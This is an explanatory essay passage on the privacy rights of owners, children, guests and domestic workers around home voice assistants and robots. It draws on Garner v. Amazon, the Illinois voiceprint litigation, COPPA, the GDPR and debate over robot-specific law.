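The fullest American test of an owner's rights is *Garner v. Amazon*, a suit that Alexa users filed in Seattle in 2021. Some plaintiffs had registered their own device, and others lived with one that someone else had registered. Judge Robert Lasnik dismissed the registered users' wiretap claims in 2022 because those users had consented to the recording, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Alexa Privacy Suit’s Registered User Wiretap Claims Axed* (2022). They could still argue that Amazon had deceived them in violation of Washington State's Consumer Protection Act. In July 2025 he let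 them pursue that claim for a nationwide class, according to *Garner v. Amazon.com, Inc*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Labaton Keller Sucharow.

He dismissed it on 31 March 2026, for reasons given in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). Summary judgment ends a claim without a trial if no reasonable jury could find for the other side.

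| What owners said Amazon had failed to disclose | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|
| Alexa wakes by mistake, and how often | Amazon had explained why this happens and had made no misleading statement about how often |
| The device sends audio from just before the wake word | Amazon's FAQs had said so since 2014 |
| Amazon kept, reviewed and used mistaken recordings | Possibly misleading before 2019, but the plaintiffs could not link any loss to it |
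| Deletion requests sometimes failed, and transcripts remained | Assumed to be misleading, but no plaintiff claimed to have tried to delete anything |
| Hundreds of employees had access | The plaintiffs identified no statement by Amazon that this contradicted |

Disclosure therefore defeated only part of the case. For the rest, the judge assumed that Amazon had misled people and asked whether it had harmed these plaintiffs. Amazon had undisputed evidence that nobody had reviewed the plaintiffs' mistaken recordings. The plaintiffs also argued that Amazon had taken valuable voice data without paying, and the judge assumed that this was a real loss. But they offered no evidence that they had read the documents they called misleading, so those documents could not have caused the loss.

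This leaves an owner who skips the terms in a poor position. She lost on practices that Amazon had clearly disclosed, even though she had never seen the disclosure, because the law considers the overall impression on a reasonable consumer. She also lost on practices that Amazon may have described misleadingly, because she had not seen the description. Each rule makes sense separately, since nobody can be deceived by a document they haven't read. Together they give a company good reason to publish accurate terms but little reason to make sure anyone reads them.

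The order also cites documents suggesting that, in ordinary use, each device activated by mistake an average of one to three times a month, accounting for about 1% of recordings. The television tests produced far higher rates, but they exposed the speakers to almost constant speech. Amazon internally called mistaken activations "exceedingly rare" but declined to describe them publicly as "very rare" because most people would eventually experience one.

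In April 2026 the owners asked the judge to reinstate the class claim, arguing that he had ignored competing evidence. Amazon opposed the request on 15 May, the last event listed in Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. No ruling appears to have been reported.

### What a child can demand

American law protects the owner's young son mainly through his parents. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a company needs a parent's consent before it collects personal information online from a child under 13, if its service is aimed at children or it knows the user is a child. As an exception, the company may use a recording of the child's speech without consent to answer the child's request, if it then deletes the recording immediately.

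On the day it announced the Ring case, the FTC also accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely by default and failing to delete all transcripts when parents asked. Amazon paid $25 million and agreed to delete inactive children's accounts. The complaint resembled the deletion claim in *Garner*, but the FTC could seek a penalty without finding a parent who had read the terms and lost money as a result.

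The amended COPPA rule adds voiceprints to the information it protects and forbids companies to keep children's data indefinitely. It also requires separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's data to third parties for purposes that are not integral to its service. The FTC counts training AI as such a purpose. The rule covers only children under 13, so it does not protect a 14-year-old. It also fits visiting children poorly, because the host who accepted the terms is not their parent.

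Children may not be bound by terms their parents accepted. Amazon argued that children who sued over Alexa voiceprints had to go to private arbitration because their parents had agreed to it. Biometric Update's *Amazon Alexa voice biometrics privacy lawsuit* reports that Judge Richard Jones rejected this argument because people who have not signed an arbitration clause are generally not bound by it.

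In the EU and the UK, a child has the same rights against a company as an adult, although a parent usually exercises them for a young child. The age at which children can consent to online services varies from 13 to 16 between EU countries and is 13 in the UK. Under the UK's Children's Code, which covers connected toys and devices, a child should see an obvious sign whenever a parent is watching or tracking them through a service. That would include the mother who considered sending a robot to bug her children's rooms, although the duty is on the company that designs the robot, not on her. A 2025 UK statute also added children's needs to the general duty to design for data protection.

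### What guests and other residents can demand

The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", so someone can photograph a friend at dinner in her flat without giving him a privacy notice.

The leading judgment on the limits of this exemption concerns František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner. After several attacks on his house, he installed a camera that filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the door of the house opposite. When someone later broke a window, the footage helped police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the recording. In December 2014, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a camera that films even part of a public space is not purely a household matter, so data-protection law applied to Ryneš. The court added that the law can allow people to film to protect their property and family.

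The Ryneš case was about a fixed camera facing outwards. A robot that stays indoors mostly films the home, so its owner probably keeps the exemption as long as she does not publish the footage. A robot that carries rubbish down a shared stairwell is closer to Ryneš's camera. Sound can cause the same problem. In 2021 an English county court ruled against a man whose Ring devices recorded a neighbour, partly because their microphones picked up conversations well beyond his property.

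The exemption protects the owner but not the manufacturer. A company that receives what the friend said at the kitchen table needs its own legal basis for using it, and it has no contract with him. Since a remark about epilepsy is health data, the company would normally need his explicit consent or one of a few narrow exceptions. On that reading, the upload was probably unlawful as well as inappropriate.

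A person recorded by someone else's voice assistant has a harder time using privacy rights than the owner does. Amazon files the recording under the owner's account and may have no way of knowing whose voice it is. The GDPR does not require a company to collect extra data just to identify someone, and doing so would reduce privacy. Giving the person a copy of the recording might also reveal what the owner said. European regulators acknowledged such people in 2021 guidance on voice assistants, which distinguishes registered, non-registered and accidental users. Draft guidance from the UK regulator in 2025 applies British law to connected devices that several people share.

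In the United States, unregistered residents did better in *Garner* than the people who had set up the devices. By 2026, four unregistered residents still had individual wiretap claims. Amazon argued that they were bound by its terms, under which the registered user accepts for everyone who uses Alexa on the account. Judge Lasnik disagreed because their claims relied on wiretap statutes, not the contract. People can use an appliance that someone else bought without knowing the terms of sale.

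The details of each household then mattered. Michael McNealy lost because he had bought a device with his wife and authorised her to register it for both of them. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband had bought and set up their device. She told the court she left technical things to him, but the judge thought this could just mean that he had put the device together.

Amazon also argued that Tesoriero had consented by using Alexa. The judge accepted this for requests, since the device needs a recording to answer one, but not for mistaken activations. Two people talking in their living room are not using technology, so they have not accepted its risks, and a privacy policy posted online does not prove that either of them knew about it. Her claim under Washington law can proceed, but only for recordings from before the lawsuit. After suing, she kept living with Alexa knowing that it could record by mistake,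 which the judge treated as consent.

If other courts follow this reasoning, people could lose protection by learning how the device works. Someone who reads a news story about misactivations might have to move out, or persuade a partner to unplug the speaker, to avoid consenting. One person may have sole control of the device in a shared home, so continuing to live there is weak evidence that the others agreed.

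The remaining plaintiffs' claims under Florida, Maryland and federal law can also go ahead where they concern mistaken recordings. Amazon did not separately analyse the Florida and Maryland statutes, so those two results are weak evidence of how strong the claims are. No court has yet found Amazon liable, and under federal law a judge or jury will have to decide whether it intercepted speech "intentionally" when it sold devices that it knew would sometimes wake by mistake.

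Federal wiretap law allows recording when one party to a conversation has consented. If an Echo wakes while its owner is talking to a friend, Amazon could argue that the owner's consent is enough. That argument fails if the Echo records the cleaner on the phone to her sister, because neither of them consented. About a dozen states require everyone's consent, which would protect the friend better.

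### The voiceprint case in Illinois

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act gives people unusually strong rights over their voiceprints. Before collecting one, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get written consent. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, without having to show they lost money.

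A group of Alexa users sued Amazon in 2019 over Voice ID, which recognises people by their voices. Amazon argued that it had done enough because the set-up screen said the feature would let Alexa "learn your voice" and users had to press a button to agree. In November 2023, the judge said the question was close but let the case continue, because Amazon had not specifically said that it was collecting a voiceprint, a biometric identifier. Registered users thus had more protection under Illinois law than in *Garner*, where a general description of Amazon's practices defeated much of their claim.

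One plaintiff, Julia Bloom Stebbins, had never enrolled. She alleged that when she spoke near Jason Stebbins's device, Amazon analysed her voice to check whether it matched his. Amazon called her a stranger whom it had no means of identifying. The judge replied that the statute does not require any relationship between the company and the person (Maatman and Zmick, 2023, *Illinois Federal Court Allows Amazon "Alexa" Privacy Class Action To Proceed*). The ruling is the most direct support for a guest's biometric rights in any of the Alexa cases, although it decided only that she could sue.

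In November 2025 the judge certified a class of everyone in Illinois for whom Amazon had created a voiceprint since June 2014. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Amazon admitted that about 1.18 million people with Illinois billing addresses had enrolled in Voice ID between 2017 and 2023. At $1,000 each, they would receive about $1.2 billion in total. All three plaintiffs now representing the class had enrolled. The 1.18 million does not include people like Bloom Stebbins, and a guest would have to show that Amazon had created a voiceprint for them too.

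Amazon objected that two of the three had enrolled in 2022, after the suit began, so they must have known what they were agreeing to. Similar reasoning cut off Tesoriero's claim. The judge noted that courts disagree on whether the Illinois statute allows such a defence at all, and did not settle the question.

An appeals court refused to hear Amazon's challenge to the certification in March 2026. The case had not settled by 7 October, and the parties were due to attempt mediation again on 29 October, according to *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (Levine, 2025), a regularly updated page on a claims website. The *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026), which began another suit in May, alleges that Amazon can hardly claim to be unfamiliar with the statute, since it names the statute as one that customers of its cloud voice services must comply with.

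Home cameras have led to similar disputes. Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection* describes a proposed class action alleging that Google's home cameras store "faceprints" of passers-by without their consent. In a suit over Ring's Familiar Faces feature, Amazon argues that the plaintiffs have not shown that it processed their faces (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). Passers-by can rarely know whether it did until the company hands over its records. Amazon also argues that people cannot use broader state laws to create biometric rights that lawmakers did not authorise. If the courts agree, people in states without a law like Illinois's may have no equivalent claim.

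### What a worker can demand

A cleaner has much the same rights against the manufacturer as a guest does, but her rights against her employer are less certain. Under the GDPR, a company that monitors workers needs a good reason and must tell them about it. It can seldom rely on their consent, because they may fear losing their jobs. It is unclear how far these rules apply to a family that employs one nanny, because the GDPR exempts purely household activities. The family can argue that looking after children at home is a household activity, while the nanny can argue that running a workplace is not purely one. The exemption does not apply to an agency or a company like Tau that collects the footage for its own business.

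The EU's AI Act may not protect the nannies who feared being judged by crying alerts. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, but a monitor that detects a baby's crying is not aimed at the nanny's emotions. The Act also mostly exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it restricts what manufacturers can sell for use in workplaces more clearly than what parents can do with those products.

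American labour law is weaker still. The main federal statute on workers' right to organise excludes people employed in a family's home, so they cannot use it to challenge surveillance that discourages them from talking to one another. A few states have filled part of the gap, including Massachusetts, which forbids employers to monitor domestic workers' private communications. An employer would break that rule by deliberately listening to a cleaner's calls through an Echo, but might not if the device woke by accident.

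Wiretap law gives a worker some protection from secret sound recording, particularly in states that require everyone's consent. Employers are mostly free to record video, except in bathrooms, changing areas and a live-in worker's bedroom. No general American law requires an employer to delete recordings of a nanny who has left, a right that the domestic workers interviewed in Britain wanted in their contracts.

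### Remote operators and training

European law already covers a remote operator who watches through a robot. Watching live video counts as processing personal data even if nobody stores it, and if the operator is outside the EU, the company must meet the rules on sending data abroad. The company should also tell people in the room when it collects data about them, but the law sets no standard way to tell a visitor who has never opened the app. The AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, but it doesn't require companies to tell them when a person is operating a machine that seems autonomous.

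In the United States, the gap is larger. Federal wiretap law protects speech, and courts have held that it does not cover silent video. Tau therefore also removes its main wiretap risk by turning off its robots' microphones. A guest could sue for intrusion on their privacy, but would have to show that the intrusion was highly offensive, which is difficult if the host invited the robot. State voyeurism laws mostly cover only secret filming of people who are undressed or in intimate situations.

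Under the GDPR, a company that reuses a recording to train a model needs a legal basis for doing so, separate from its basis for answering the request. It may be able to rely on its legitimate interests, but it has to weigh them against those of the people recorded, which is harder when one of them is a guest who never saw the terms.

The EU may soon relax this rule. On 21 October 2026, member states agreed their position on changes to the GDPR (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to make it easier to train AI on personal data, and Rudl expects the position to be controversial (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). They would keep the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the law would still cover household recordings. The privacy group noyb called the decision "digital expropriation"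 (*AI*, 2026). None of these changes is law yet, because the Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament.

An American owner who registers a device has much less protection against the use of recordings for training. Judge Lasnik found that Amazon had disclosed that it used recordings to improve its "services" and had not limited that word to Alexa. He also cited an earlier case in which another judge held that Amazon's policies covered the use of Alexa data for advertising. Amazon won that case on appeal in 2024. The remedy can be strong when a regulator proves a violation. Tau says it cannot "un-train" a model, but the Ring settlement shows the FTC can make a company delete one.

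### Inferences and health

European law covers conclusions about a person as well as the data that led to them. In a 2022 judgment about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the Court of Justice held that naming someone's partner could reveal their sexual orientation and so counted as sensitive data. By the same logic, a robot's record of tablets and unsteady walking could be health data even if it never contains the word "epilepsy". But a person can't challenge an inference without knowing it exists, and the Data Act won't help them find it because it excludes information that a company infers from a device's readings.

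American health-privacy law depends on who holds the information rather than how sensitive it is. HIPAA, the health-records law, does not normally cover a robot bought from a shop, even one that records every fall and missed tablet. But it does cover companies that handle data for health-care providers. If a hospital gives a patient the same robot and receives its reports, the manufacturer would probably have to follow HIPAA as the hospital's contractor, though the patient might reasonably see no difference.

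Other laws fill some of these gaps. The FTC has penalised health apps for sharing data after promising not to, and California treats many inferences as personal information. Washington's My Health My Data Act goes further by protecting health information outside HIPAA, including what a company infers from other data, and by letting people sue. However, it excludes anyone acting in an employment context. If a home robot inferred a person's diagnosis, its manufacturer could argue that the Act protects a dinner guest but not a cleaner.

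### When a robot or its maker changes hands

A second-hand robot may still contain its last owner's maps and pictures. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to let users permanently remove their data from a device, but it does not require sellers to erase that data before a sale.

American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of customers' personal information if the company's privacy policy promised not to transfer it. The court may then appoint a privacy ombudsman and must consider whether the sale would break other laws. But iRobot's policy allowed transfers as part of a sale, so this restriction would have done little. The law also protects only certain identifying details that customers themselves provided, so it doesn't cover a guest whose feet appear in a photograph.

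iRobot's case avoids even that rule. In December 2025 it agreed to become the property of Picea, its Chinese manufacturer, through a court-supervised reorganisation. The same company would keep the data while its owner changed. European law is stronger on paper, because the original purposes and users' rights still apply under a new owner. It does not let customers choose the owner, and someone who trusted an American maker with a map of her bedroom may not trust its successor.

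### Enforcement

The *Garner* plaintiffs who kept their claims could not sue as a group. Judge Lasnik had refused to certify a class of unregistered residents in 2025 because they had no method for counting the unauthorised recordings of each person, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025). Few people will hire a lawyer over a handful of accidental recordings. Illinois avoids part of this problem by setting damages for each person, which is why a case about a set-up screen could be worth more than a billion dollars. This also supports the objection that the penalty may have little to do with any harm. In 2024, Illinois lawmakers limited people to one recovery for repeated collection of the same biometric by the same method.

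Regulators can act without a plaintiff who has proof of purchase. In August 2019, soon after reports that contractors were listening to Google Assistant recordings, Hamburg's data-protection authority began proceedings to stop the practice, and Google suspended it across the EU. American users did not get a settlement until 2026. Regulators can also help private plaintiffs. After Amazon settled with the FTC, the *Garner* plaintiffs obtained an order for potentially millions of related documents.

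Regulators usually act after a leak or a complaint, and bystanders who do not know about a recording cannot complain about it. Like technical auditors, regulators also struggle to inspect what happens on a company's servers.

### Does existing law suffice?

One argument for relying on existing law is that it is broad. The GDPR applies to humanoid robots as it does to websites, and the FTC acted against Ring without a robot statute. In Illinois, a judge allowed a bystander's claim to proceed under a 2008 law that predates smart speakers. The American judge Frank Easterbrook made a general version of this argument in 1996, when he compared internet law to a "law of the horse". Rules about sales, injuries and licences already covered horses, he argued, and collecting them under one title would not improve them.

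A law specifically for home robots would also be hard to write in practice. With so few humanoids in homes, lawmakers would be guessing which harms will matter. They would also have to define a robot, and a rule for machines that move would not cover the NEO head that 1X showed working on a shelf.

Margot Kaminski, an American law professor, set out the opposing case in *Robots in the Home: What Will We Have Agreed To?* (2015). American privacy law often asks whether someone had permission to enter a place or to record there. A household robot has been invited in, so the question is what the invitation covered. People who let a robot vacuum the hall may not have agreed to let it enter a bedroom or record them. Kaminski also asked how the law should treat a machine whose appearance leads people to reveal more than they intended.

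Kaminski returned to the subject with the roboticists Matthew Rueben, William Smart and Cindy Grimm in *Averting Robot Eyes* (2017), which proposed five principles for designing home robots. Data minimization, a specified purpose and limits on use are familiar from data-protection law. The other two address issues that arise because a robot has a body. "Honest anthropomorphism" means that a robot's human features should not mislead people. A robot should not, for example, turn its face away while another camera keeps filming. "Dynamic feedback and participation" means that people should be able to see what the robot is doing and influence it as it happens, not only at set-up. They also warned that regulating a technology this early has drawbacks.

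Existing law could cover a deceptive robot face. The FTC, for instance, could treat it as a deceptive practice, but until the agency brought a case, manufacturers would have to guess what was allowed. With a specific rule, they would know in advance. The argument for such a rule is stronger for features that someone in the room needs to interpret at once, such as a sign that a remote person is watching. Every manufacturer could comply with the GDPR in its own way and still leave a visitor unable to tell what each light meant.

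The EU has recently moved away from overlapping rules for robots. An amendment to the AI Act took effect in July 2026, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that most of the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add requirements to the EU's machinery law. Those will concern health and safety, so they may keep a humanoid from injuring people without limiting what it films. They may also not apply to every home robot, since the machinery law excludes many household appliances that other product rules cover.

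The most important gaps mostly apply to fixed cameras as well as robots. Both need an option without recording, a visible sign of remote viewing, a way for guests to stop a recording, and deletion of recordings when a worker leaves. Lawmakers could attach these duties to any device that sends sound or pictures out of a home, without having to decide whether it counts as a robot. Access to rooms is the main exception, because robots move. Lawmakers could require a robot's maker to ask permission again before the robot, or the person steering it, enters a room where someone is sleeping.
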